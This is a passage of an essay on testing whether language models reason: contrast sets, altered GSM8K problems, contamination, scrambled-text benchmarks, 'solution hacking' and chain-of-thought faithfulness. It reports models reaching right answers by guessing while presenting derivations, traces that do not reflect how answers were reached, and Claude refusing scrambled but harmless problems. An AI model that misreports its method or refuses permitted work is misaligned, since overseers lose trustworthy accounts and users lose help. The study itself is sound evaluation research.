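Joshi and He (2021) offer another explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose that a premise describes two children eating pizza, and a worker makes the hypothesis "two children are eating" false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears with both labels, as an irrelevant word would, so the model learns to ignore it. But changing "two" to "three" would also have made the hypothesis false. Editing one relevant feature can therefore teach a model to ignore the other relevant features along with the shortcuts.

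Joshi and He's experiments support this. After training on edits that inserted words, RoBERTa scored 79.3% on new edits of the same kind, but only 55.0% on edits that added or removed a negation. After training on the same amount of ordinary data, it scored 69.3% on the negation edits. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose when Joshi and He used more kinds of edits without increasing the amount of data.

Work on automatic editing also suggests that varied edits help in training. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) used real text to guide a language model towards more varied edits, and training on them improved results on other data more than competing methods did. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed larger changes than a careful human editor would make, and in some settings the resulting edits were better training data than handwritten ones. The best edits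 for training may therefore differ from the best edits for testing, where a small change makes it easier to see what the model missed.

### How much does passing show?

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A contrast set can show that a model doesn't follow the intended rule near a test item, but it can't confirm that the model does, because nobody can make every possible edit to the item.

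Even a single review can be edited in many ways. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers, whose changes overlapped by only about 25% on average. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) presents a program that looks for small edits that reverse a model's prediction. On average, the program changed only about 30% of the words that human editors had changed in the same reviews.

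A program can search far more nearby inputs than people can write, but the right answers for those inputs aren't always known. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) compared two handwritten-digit classifiers whose accuracies were about one percentage point apart. Small changes to the internal representation of an image reversed the answer 65 percentage points more often for one classifier than for the other. Some of the changed representations may not correspond to any real image, so we can't say which classifier was right more often on them.

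I think "only negative predictive power" is too pessimistic. Passing many different edits doesn't prove that a model uses the intended rule, but it makes that more probable, because the model has avoided many shortcuts that would have failed. A single wrong answer isn't conclusive either. It can be a slip or a bad label, so it takes a pattern of mistakes to count strongly against the intended rule.

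Suppose that after an ordinary test the intended rule has a probability of 20%, and shortcuts that would also pass the test have the other 80%. If a model using the intended rule passes every edit, and each new kind of edit rules out half of the remaining shortcuts, the probability of the intended rule rises to 67% after three kinds and 94% after six. But if half of the original shortcuts pass every kind of edit that the editors think of, it can never exceed

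0.20 / (0.20 + 0.40) = 33%.

Once a model has passed many edits of one kind, more edits of that kind add very little evidence, because the model can still fail on other kinds. In Joshi and He's results, the model that did well on insertions did badly on negations. Edits by someone with different ideas about what could go wrong provide more evidence.

Passing is also weaker evidence if the model has trained on similar edits. BERT scored 95.1% on revised film reviews after training on other revised reviews, so this was another in-distribution test. The revisions may also contain clues of their own. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Gardner and colleagues therefore don't provide contrast sets for training.

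### Asking a model to change a question and change it back

Someone has to work out the right answer to each edited item in a contrast set. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, propose a test for language models that avoids most of this work, called double counterfactual consistency:

1. The model answers a question, such as how many pencils there are in three boxes of 12.
2. It changes the question, for example to boxes of 10, and answers the new version.
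3. It reverses the change and answers the original question again.

The model passes if its first and third answers match. The researchers don't need to know the right answers, although they usually include a few worked examples in the prompt.

A model can pass despite answering incorrectly, for example with 35, 30 and 35. Lin and colleagues see this as an advantage because it separates consistency from accuracy. But a model can also pass with 36, 7 and 36. The third question repeats the first, so a model can answer it without having understood the change. A contrast set would reveal the error in the second answer.

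Lin and colleagues tried the test on six fairly small models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most models scored higher on accuracy than on consistency, which the researchers take as a sign of memorisation. On CruxEval, which asks about the inputs and outputs of short programs, the models were generally more consistent than accurate. Accuracy and consistency were both low on harder competition problems.

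The GSM8K result could have explanations other than memorisation. A model could solve the original problem by a valid process and still fail the test, because to pass it must also write a sensible change and then undo it. In failed examples from Phi-4 and Qwen3 8B, the models undid the change incorrectly.

The test can also improve answers. Models that retried until their first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average, often did better on altered school mathematics problems. Results on altered programming problems were mixed. Lin and colleagues also rewarded models for agreement during training, but a model trained for too long could learn to repeat its first answer. Running the three steps separately prevents this by hiding the first answer from the model at the third step, but it takes more computation.

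## Does the argument still hold for today's language models?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained networks on one part of a single dataset and tested them on the rest, so it was clear what "in-distribution" meant. Developers train today's language models on a large share of the public web, and then on many tasks that resemble published benchmarks. Outsiders rarely know exactly what the training data contains, so they often can't tell whether a test is in-distribution for a particular model.

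The argument about the disagreement region still holds after this change, because training data doesn't affect how often two rules give different answers on a test. But broad training should make a model less likely to learn a narrow rule in the first place, since a rule that works only on photo captions, for example, does badly on most of the web. However, a model trained on most of the web may also have been trained on the test itself.

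### Copied items, practice and familiar templates

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Suppose that a share c of the test items are copies, that the model gets all of these right from memory, and that its accuracy on new items is a. Its score is then

s = c + (1 − c)a, so a = (s − c) / (1 − c).

If a fifth of the test items are copies of training items and the model gets all of those right, a score of 80% means 75% accuracy on new items, and a score of 95% means about 94%. Contamination on this scale can't make a weak model look excellent. If all the items are copies, the score carries no information about accuracy on new ones, like the nearest neighbour method's perfect score on its own training set.

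A model may also have been trained on thousands of similar tasks without seeing any test item. Its score is then like an ordinary held-out score, which shows how well the model does on tasks of that kind but not whether it has a broader ability.

New items can also follow a familiar template, such as an old word problem with different names and numbers. A model can solve these by applying a memorised procedure, though not by recalling a memorised answer. The procedure may be valid. For example, a pupil who has learned to multiply minutes by the price per minute can correctly work out a phone bill charged only by the minute. The method becomes a shortcut if the pupil also uses it on a bill with a fixed monthly fee.

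### Practice that improves only the practised test

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In a typical test question, Anna puts a ball in a box and leaves, Ben moves the ball to a basket, and the model must predict where Anna will look for it. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on such questions. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and a program rewarded it mainly for correct answers. They trained seven versions, each on a different combination of three benchmarks, with 900 questions from each benchmark used.

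Training on a benchmark raised accuracy on new questions from it by about 65 percentage points for FANToM, 35 for HiToM and 22 for ExploreToM. The trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8% on OpenToM, a benchmark none of them had trained on, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model when asked to reason step by step. Changing the answer format also removed most of the gain. When FANToM questions asked for a list of the characters who knew something, the best version scored 45.9%, compared with 43.0% for the untrained model.

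HiToM also gives a clue to what the model had learned. Its questions involve nested beliefs. A first-order question asks what Anna believes, a second-order question asks what Ben thinks Anna believes, and so on. The table shows percent accuracy for the untrained model and for the version trained only on the first three orders.

| | First order | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasoning step by step | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
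| Trained on orders one to three | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

The 94.2% score on fourth-order questions is weak evidence of generalisation, even though the model had never trained on them, because the model did better on longer chains than on shorter ones. A model that kept track of each character's beliefs should do worse as the chains get longer. Sarangi and Salam conclude that it had learned statistical patterns in the stories, which HiToM generates from templates. They tested only one small model, so a larger one might learn something more general from the same questions.

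*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports a related effect in Anthropic's experiments with training meant to improve the behaviour of older Claude models. Training directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved a model's score on that test but not its results on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas, a different task, cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. A good score was therefore better evidence of a general change when the model had not been trained on similar cases.

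### New numbers in school mathematics

The longest dispute about altered tests concerns GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that need only the four basic operations. In 2024 the best language models got about 95% of its test problems right, and the problems had been public since 2021, so it was reasonable to suspect that the models had seen them in training.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the test problems into templates. They replaced names and numbers with variables, added conditions such as requiring a division to give a whole number, and generated 50 versions of each problem. They then ran 25 models on the resulting 50 tests of 100 problems each. Like most edits in a contrast set, new numbers change the right answer, so a memorised answer would usually be wrong.

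They also made some problems longer. One problem is to find the cost of a 60-minute call when the price per minute drops after 10 minutes. The longest version adds another drop after 25 minutes and a discount on bills over $10.

Other versions included a clause that shouldn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

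The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models were matching patterns from their training data, not reasoning formally, and many people took this to apply to language models in general. But even in the original results, changing the names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o's accuracy, and o1-mini did slightly better on the changed versions. The large drops in stronger models' accuracy came from adding irrelevant clauses.

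### How much of the fall could be chance?

One reported sign of fragility was that a model's score varied between the 50 tests, although only names and numbers differed. Gemma2-9b's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, which is about what chance would produce. Its average was 79.1%, and a model with a 79.1% chance of solving each problem would have scores on 100 problems with a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. The actual standard deviation was 3.0 points. The highest and lowest of 50 scores usually lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so even with the smaller figure, a gap of about 13 points would be expected.

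Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that this is the wrong comparison. A pupil who understands a problem should solve every version of it, and one who doesn't should solve none, so the scores should hardly vary. This is a fair point, and the data allow a rough check. If p_j is the model's chance of solving a version of problem j, the variance of its score on 100 problems is

Σ p_j(1 − p_j).

This is zero if every p_j is 0 or 1, and about 16.5 if they are all 0.791. For Gemma2-9b it was about 8.9, so the model often solved one version of a problem and failed another. But the calculation can't show why, because occasional arithmetic slips would have the same effect as relying on familiar numbers.

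Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov pointed out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that whether the fall in scores from the original problems to the new versions is statistically significant also depends on the sampling error in the original score. A model that gets 87 of 100 problems right has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, but the statistical test that Mirzadeh and colleagues used treated the 87% as exact. They have since acknowledged that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

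Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, went further and ran 20 of the 25 models again. They used a statistical model that allows for some problems being harder than others:

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = b + u_j + vV.

Here P is the probability of a right answer, b is the model's general level, u_j is how easy problem j is in any version, and V is 0 for the original and 1 for a new version. The main number is v, the effect of being a new version. To see how uncertain v was, they estimated it again 2,000 times for each model, each time using 100 problems drawn at random from the 100 with repeats allowed, and counted how often its sign changed.

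Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new versions at the usual 5% threshold. But 20 such tests would produce one false positive on average even if there were no effect. A standard correction for this requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the next smallest at most 0.05/19, and so on. After this correction, only Microsoft's Phi-2 did significantly worse.

### One large fall that did not come back

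The 2026 repeat also produced some very different numbers. The table gives the 2024 and 2026 accuracy, in percent, on the original problems and the new versions.

| Model | 2024: original | 2024: new | 2026: original | 2026: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b | 50.0 | 25.6 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 33.0 | 25.6 | 31.0 | 22.8 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 86.0 | 82.6 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 60.0 | 39.7 |
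| Llama3-8b | 61.0 | 74.6 | 55.0 | 47.4 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 77.0 | 69.9 |

Gemma-7b had the largest fall in 2024, at 24.4 points, but it lost only 0.3 points in the repeat. The 2024 results list the same score and standard deviation on the new versions for Gemma-7b and Gemma-7b-it, which was trained further to follow instructions. In the repeat, Gemma-7b-it scored close to that figure, while Gemma-7b scored far from it. Most likely, someone copied one model's result into the other's row. The same mistake could explain why Llama3-8b appeared to gain 13.6 points in 2024, since it shares its score with Llama3-8b-instruct.

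Some models' scores on the original problems also changed by many points, which is harder to explain. The developers may have updated the published models, or the prompts may have differed slightly.

The repeat does not rule out an effect from new names and numbers. Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the new versions, and the average fall across all 20 was 5.3 points. With only 100 original problems, a real fall can easily miss the threshold, as Llama3-8b-instruct's 7.1-point fall did. The 19 falls are not independent evidence, because the models answered the same problems and several come from the same developer, but so many falls still suggest a common cause.

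### Harder arithmetic

One possible explanation is that the new versions contain larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the two sets of problems. At the cutoff where the sets differ most, the share of numbers at or below the cutoff is 12 percentage points lower in the new versions. To measure the arithmetic load of a problem, they added up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, so a problem with 20 and 300 has a load of about 1.3 + 2.5 = 3.8. When they controlled for this load, the effect of being a new version was no longer significant for four of the eight language models.

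They also asked the eight models to write a short program for each problem, so that a computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2 had lost 20.3 points on the new versions with the original prompt, but it gained 3.6 points with one style of program and lost 2.2 with another. Apparently, Phi-2 could set up the new problems about as well as the old ones but made more mistakes in calculating the answers. This affects how to interpret the fall, because most people who say that a model can't reason don't mean that it makes multiplication errors.

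Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this explanation and rejected it. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. This small difference accumulates over several calculations. If a problem takes four and errors are independent, all four will be right 95.7% of the time at the higher rate and 93.4% at the lower one. That would account for 2.3 points of the 7.9-point fall they reported for this model, so arithmetic explains some of the fall but probably not all.

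For two of the eight models, Gemma2-9b and the mathematics model Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than the repetition of learned patterns. They suspect that Gemma-2b has trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which object, because its accuracy no longer fell when the worked examples in the prompt began by listing the given quantities. Llama3-8b did far worse on both old and new problems with two prompts that reworded the worked examples, and it often returned nothing. Długosz and colleagues suggest that it couldn't follow an unfamiliar format and solve a problem at the same time. Their replication doesn't cover the longer problems or the irrelevant clauses, and none of its models has more than 27 billion parameters.

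### Is the irrelevant clause really irrelevant?

Adding irrelevant clauses caused the largest drops in accuracy, and a drop from 94.9% to 63.1% is too large to be due to chance. But a reader could reasonably take the mention that five kiwis were small to mean that those five shouldn't count.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the problems containing irrelevant clauses. The experiment therefore used Opus 4.6 to write new ones, of which 945 were usable. It then used GPT-5.5 to check whether each clause was truly irrelevant. Only 117 passed, although Opus had been instructed to write clauses that made no difference.

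In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which could well change the total. In an accepted one, a worker had taken three unpaid days off in February, but the question was about a later month.

With all the clauses, accuracy fell by about as much as in 2024. With only the 117 accepted clauses, it fell by 0 to 2 points, and no drop was statistically significant. The result was the same with a more lenient judge, which accepted 36% of the clauses instead of 12%.

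The selection makes this result harder to interpret. The judge is itself a language model, so it may accept the clauses that language models easily ignore, and the remaining problems could be easier as well as clearer. The 117 problems are too few to detect a fall of a few points, but enough to exclude anything like the original 32-point fall on clauses of this kind.

Ambiguity can't explain every mistake from 2024 either. One problem lists the prices of school supplies Liam is buying and asks how much he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The question is plainly about the present, so the answer is $291, but OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave two small models eight worked examples in which the right solution ignored a similar clause. The examples should have made clear what the questioner wanted, but they didn't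 help. Some models of 2024 were bad at ignoring irrelevant information, but the size of the published drops in accuracy is not a reliable measure of how bad they were.

### Newer models on rewritten problems

Models released since 2024 lose little accuracy when the names and numbers in a problem change. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 model configurations on GSM-Symbolic, and most lost between 0.5 and 3.5 points. GPT-5 lost 1.3 points at medium reasoning effort.

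They then rewrote whole scenarios but kept the calculation and the answer. A problem about a plague that infects people might become one about a rumour that spreads. On rewritten GSM8K problems, the losses ranged from 2.6 to 6.8 points. When they rewrote problems that already had new names and numbers, GPT-5 lost 7.6 points.

People checked every rewritten problem, so faulty questions are unlikely to explain much of the drop in scores, but the way problems were selected could. Before the main test, three other models tried each rewritten problem. If some got it right and others got it wrong, it stayed in the set. If all three did equally well or badly, it stayed only if its wording was neither too close to the original nor too far from it. This rule favours problems that models find difficult, so scores would fall even if the new scenarios made no difference.

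*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models on 4,473 altered versions of the 100 problems used in GSM-Symbolic, with up to five levels of severity for each kind of change. The stronger models handled rewording, misspellings and odd formatting well, but all four did badly on two other kinds of change.

One problem had an impossible premise. The models should have pointed this out, but they usually calculated an answer anyway. This shows a gap between solving familiar problems and understanding them, because a valid method includes checking that the question makes sense.

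The other was an added instruction that conflicted with the task, such as an order to ignore the problem's own rules. Failure here is harder to interpret, because a model that follows the added instruction may still be able to solve the original problem.

### Competition problems in scrambled text

School mathematics is now too easy to separate the strongest models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) takes problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American competition for school students, and alters the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Some alterations reverse the order of the words or the letters within each word. Others mix two problems together, replace words with their opposites and supply a key, or write the problem along a path that winds through a grid. In nearly every case, the prompt explains how to undo the alteration,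 and a person with pen and paper could do it.

The average falls in accuracy for five of the eight models were:

| Model | Weights public? | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | 47% |
| Nemotron-7B | Yes | 53% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | No | 52% |

Claude's figure has a different cause from the others. The model refused to answer most of the prompts with rearranged symbols, and the researchers counted each refusal as a wrong answer. They suspect that its safety filters flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. A refusal doesn't show how the model would have solved the problem. The same model lost at most 2 points on the school problems with accepted irrelevant clauses.

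Many of the open models' failures probably come from trouble reading the text. Language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, and scrambling the letters breaks up the familiar chunks. On the 2024 problems, Qwen3-30B scored 16% when the text wound through the grid row by row and about 1% when it wound column by column. Gemini scored 99% and 65% on the same two versions. The mathematics was identical, so the direction of the text accounts for Gemini's 34-point difference.

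The length limit may explain some of the other failures. The researchers stopped every answer at about 32,000 tokens (chunks of text) and counted unfinished answers as wrong. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and got nothing right. It may have been stuck in a loop, as Golikov and colleagues believe, in which case a higher limit would not have helped.

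In a second experiment, they removed the reading problem by giving models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. All the open models did worse on the last problem than when they received it alone. The researchers attribute this to the models drawing on the earlier working while solving the final problem. In some of the open models, they found that 10 to 16.5% of attention in the middle and late layers went to the earlier problems. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the models might have made the same mistakes with less attention there. Either way, a model can lose accuracy in a cluttered prompt even if its method for a single problem is valid.

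Good results on this benchmark are limited evidence too, because none of the 13 alterations changes the right answer and the original problems are public. A model that unscrambles the text and recognises the problem can give a remembered answer. GPT-5.4's small drop therefore shows that the model can read scrambled text very well, but is weaker evidence against contamination than a good score on problems with new numbers would be.

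### Tests built to be unfamiliar

Altered problems still closely resemble familiar ones, so another approach is to invent a kind of task that models have had no chance to practise. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive environments, like simple video games, in which the player has to work out by experiment what the goal is and how things work. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve all of the environments when the test was released in March 2026, while the leading AI models scored below 1%. Models at that time were already close to perfect on school mathematics, so high scores in mathematics did not predict how they would do on this test.

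The scores then rose quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

The strongest current models can therefore solve most of a test that all of their predecessors failed eight months earlier. This result and the small drops in accuracy on altered mathematics problems are hard to explain if language models only repeat solutions they have seen. The shortcuts that would explain the failures of 2024, such as turning every number in a problem into a calculation, can't produce these results. A right answer may still come from an invalid method, but that method would have to work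 on a much wider range of problems than those shortcuts do.

How far the ability extends is less certain. Astra's two results differ by almost 30 points, so the score depends on the setup as well as the model. ARC-AGI-3 was also most unfamiliar in March. Since then, developers have been able to build similar games and train on them, and the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from that training. In the theory-of-mind experiment, training raised the score on one benchmark by 65 points and left another unchanged. The first scores on the next unfamiliar kind of task, before developers have had time to train for it, will be better evidence than further gains on ARC-AGI-3.

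## Does the written working show how the answer was reached?

Most current language models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. If the trace showed how the model reached its answer, researchers would have much less need to infer the method from right and wrong answers to altered problems.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue for process-based evaluation, in which tests of reasoning assess the trace (the written working) as well as the answer. From the answer alone, we can't tell which step failed if it is wrong, or whether the model worked it out or remembered it if it is right. They recommend checking whether the trace is valid and faithful. It is valid if its steps are correct by the rules of the subject and together support the answer, and faithful if the model relied on those steps to reach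 the answer.

A trace can be faithful without being valid, and vice versa. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is right. The written working is faithful, because it shows how the pupil got the answer, but it isn't valid, and the same method gives a wrong answer for 26/64. The 2026 paper *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* deliberately produced the opposite case by giving models the correct answer and asking for convincing steps that lead to it. Those steps may all be valid, but they aren't faithful, because the model had the answer before it wrote them.

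A valid trace is enough to justify the answer to one problem, but to predict how the model will do on the next, we also need to know whether the trace is faithful.

### Solution hacking

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied how often models get right answers to hard science problems without a proper derivation. They call a solution hacked if its answer is right but, at an essential step, it replaces the reasoning that the problem is meant to test with something like guessing or numerical search. Three questions decide whether a solution counts:

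- Does the replaced step matter? Guessing a minor intermediate value is not a hack.
- Does the method avoid the tested ability, or is it another legitimate way of using it? A solution may differ from the reference solution.
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that the answer fits some of the conditions?

In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root (about 200,162), tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until a product matched. The answer was right, but Ren and colleagues count the solution as hacked because the model used a local search instead of the number theory they expected.

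In a chemistry problem, the model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that this was 81% thallium, and stopped. It never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so its working did not rule them out.

Experts with PhDs in the relevant subject labelled 300 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and judged 35.2% to be hacked. The sample deliberately included many solutions that an automatic judge had flagged, so this figure isn't an estimate of the overall rate.

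Ren and colleagues then used the labels to build a better judge, a majority vote of three language models in which no model judges its own work. It found 61% of the solutions the experts had labelled as hacked, and wrongly flagged 17% of those the experts had accepted. Some hacks are hard to spot without redoing the work. One solution described an exhaustive check that a number was prime, and an earlier version of the judge accepted it. An expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867.

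The judge flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems, and 37.4% of solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test written by experts. These figures include solutions with wrong answers. Among solutions with correct answers to the two harder kinds of problem, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% across eleven models. The table shows the percentages for seven of those models.

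| Model | Right answers | Share of right answers flagged | Right and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6 | 17.8 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

Gemini comes fifth by final-answer accuracy but second when only unflagged solutions count. GPT-5.5 drops from first to third.

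Ren and colleagues describe all these rates as lower bounds because the judge's misses outnumbered its false alarms. But this is true only if hacking is common enough. If the true share of solutions that are hacks is h, a judge with these error rates flags 0.61h + 0.17(1 − h) of solutions, which is less than h only if h is above about 30%.

The 17% is probably too high for ordinary solutions, since the sample contained so many doubtful ones, and the judge flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems. When Ren and colleagues corrected the earlier judge's rates for how they had chosen the sample, the estimates rose in all three subjects. The rates for hard problems may well be too low, but a single low figure, such as Gemini's 8.2%, could be too high or too low.

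### When guessing and checking is a good method

Mathematicians and scientists often guess, and this is fine if they then check the guess properly. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a kind of search in which each step depends on the results of earlier steps. A solution that contains a search may therefore be good reasoning.

This objection succeeds against the prime-number example. Every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so once the model finds six primes with the right product, no other answer is possible. The working establishes the answer, and the method would work on other problems of the same kind. Like the stored table of products, it is an unintended method but not a shortcut. The solution doesn't show the number theory that the problem was meant to test.

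The thallium solution is different because its check was inconclusive. In another case, a model had to find the longest tour through 1,038 evenly spaced points on a circle. It stated a formula as known, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and used it for 1,038 without proving it in general.

Ren and colleagues allow for part of the objection. Under their rules, a solution can go through every case, or test candidates if this is a recognised method and the check is conclusive. They would also accept remembering a fact on a test of knowledge. But their definition covers both solutions that fail to establish the answer and solutions that establish it in an unintended way, and the published rates don't separate them.

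The objection probably applies to a minority of cases. Numerical search and listing candidates made up about 16% of the flagged solutions in mathematics and less than 6% in physics and chemistry. Far more solutions relied on a guessed formula or a guessed answer. This breakdown is rough, because the earlier judge and the experts chose the same kind of hack for only 48% of the solutions that both had flagged.

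Checking each step for errors would be a poor substitute. Ren and colleagues ran an automatic step checker on solutions with correct answers. It found no errors in 14.7% of the hacked solutions, since a search can be free of mistakes, and it flagged 53.0% of the others for small slips.

### Telling models not to guess

If models guess only because it is easier, they should be able to derive many of the same answers when told to. Ren and colleagues tested this with several instructions. The strictest required the model to name its method in advance, use only that method, and mark each key step as derived or guessed. If it had guessed a key step, it had to write that it could not solve the problem rigorously.

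On a set of hard mathematics problems, this instruction led the models to give up on 27.3% of the problems and lowered final-answer accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share of answers that were correct and not flagged fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%, so about 7 of the 13.3 points lost came from flagged solutions and 6 from unflagged ones. The instruction therefore removed many guesses, but it also stopped the models from solving some problems they could solve properly.

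A milder instruction, which allowed exhaustive search where that was the intended method, avoided most of this loss. Across all three subjects, it lowered accuracy from 41.5% to 39.8%, while the share of answers that were both correct and unflagged rose from 34.7% to 35.1%.

Ren and colleagues conclude that the models mostly could not derive the answers they had guessed, at least on the hardest problems. On competition mathematics, however, the share of correct and unflagged solutions rose from 51.9% to 56.2% when the instruction required proof that no other answer was possible, so the models could apparently derive some of the answers they had guessed.

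These results depend on the judge, which uses the same expert labels as the instructions. A model instructed on the judge's criteria could present a guess more convincingly without changing how it found the answer. Ren and colleagues let the models give up, partly to reduce this risk.

They suspect that training encourages guessing, because developers often reward a model when its final answer matches the reference, and a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a derivation. They haven't tested this. Newer versions of a model usually had fewer flagged solutions, but not always. For Claude Opus, the share of solutions flagged fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. The study doesn't include later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

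### Changing the trace and watching the answer

An expert can often judge whether a trace is valid by reading it, but reading can't show whether it is faithful. To test that, researchers change something and check whether the answer changes.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, give a strict definition of faithfulness. Let z be the question, x the trace and y the answer. The trace is faithful if

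p(y | z, x) = p(y | x),

which means that once the trace is fixed, the question has no further effect on the answer. An ordinary language model can look back at the question while it writes its answer, so nothing forces it to use the trace.

Common tests include the following:

- **Early answering.** Cut the trace off after each sentence and ask for the answer. If the model already gives its final answer after two sentences of twenty, it probably didn't need the rest.
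- **Filler.** Replace the whole trace with dots.
- **Corruption.** Make one step wrong, delete everything after it, and let the model answer.
- **A different question.** Keep the trace but change the question. If the answer changes, some information is bypassing the trace.

Such tests often show that part of the trace makes little difference to the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that the steps a model writes after settling on an answer have limited effect on that answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites similar work by Boppana and colleagues, who call this kind of writing "performative".

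It may be possible to make models depend more on their traces. Wang and colleagues trained models on examples where the answer had to follow the trace even when the question was misleading or missing. They also blocked the models' access to the question while the models wrote the answer. Across three models and four sets of problems, faithfulness scores were on average 37% higher than with the best earlier methods, and accuracy stayed competitive.

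The tests can understate or overstate how much a model's answer depends on its trace. If a researcher inserts an arithmetic mistake, the model may detect it and still give the right answer. The test then counts the trace as unfaithful because the answer hasn't changed, even though the model read the trace closely enough to detect the mistake. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to a corrupted trace can depend on where the trace states the answer. If the model copies the answer from the last line, changing that line changes the answer, even if the earlier steps had no effect on it.

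Faithfulness scores also depend on which problems are included. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses the corruption test, follows the common practice of including only problems the model got right. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) points out that this changes what the average measures. For example, suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right, and its traces are faithful on 60 of those 80 but on only 5 of the 20 it gets wrong. The published figure would be 75%, but the figure for all 100 problems would be 65%.

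### Planting a hint

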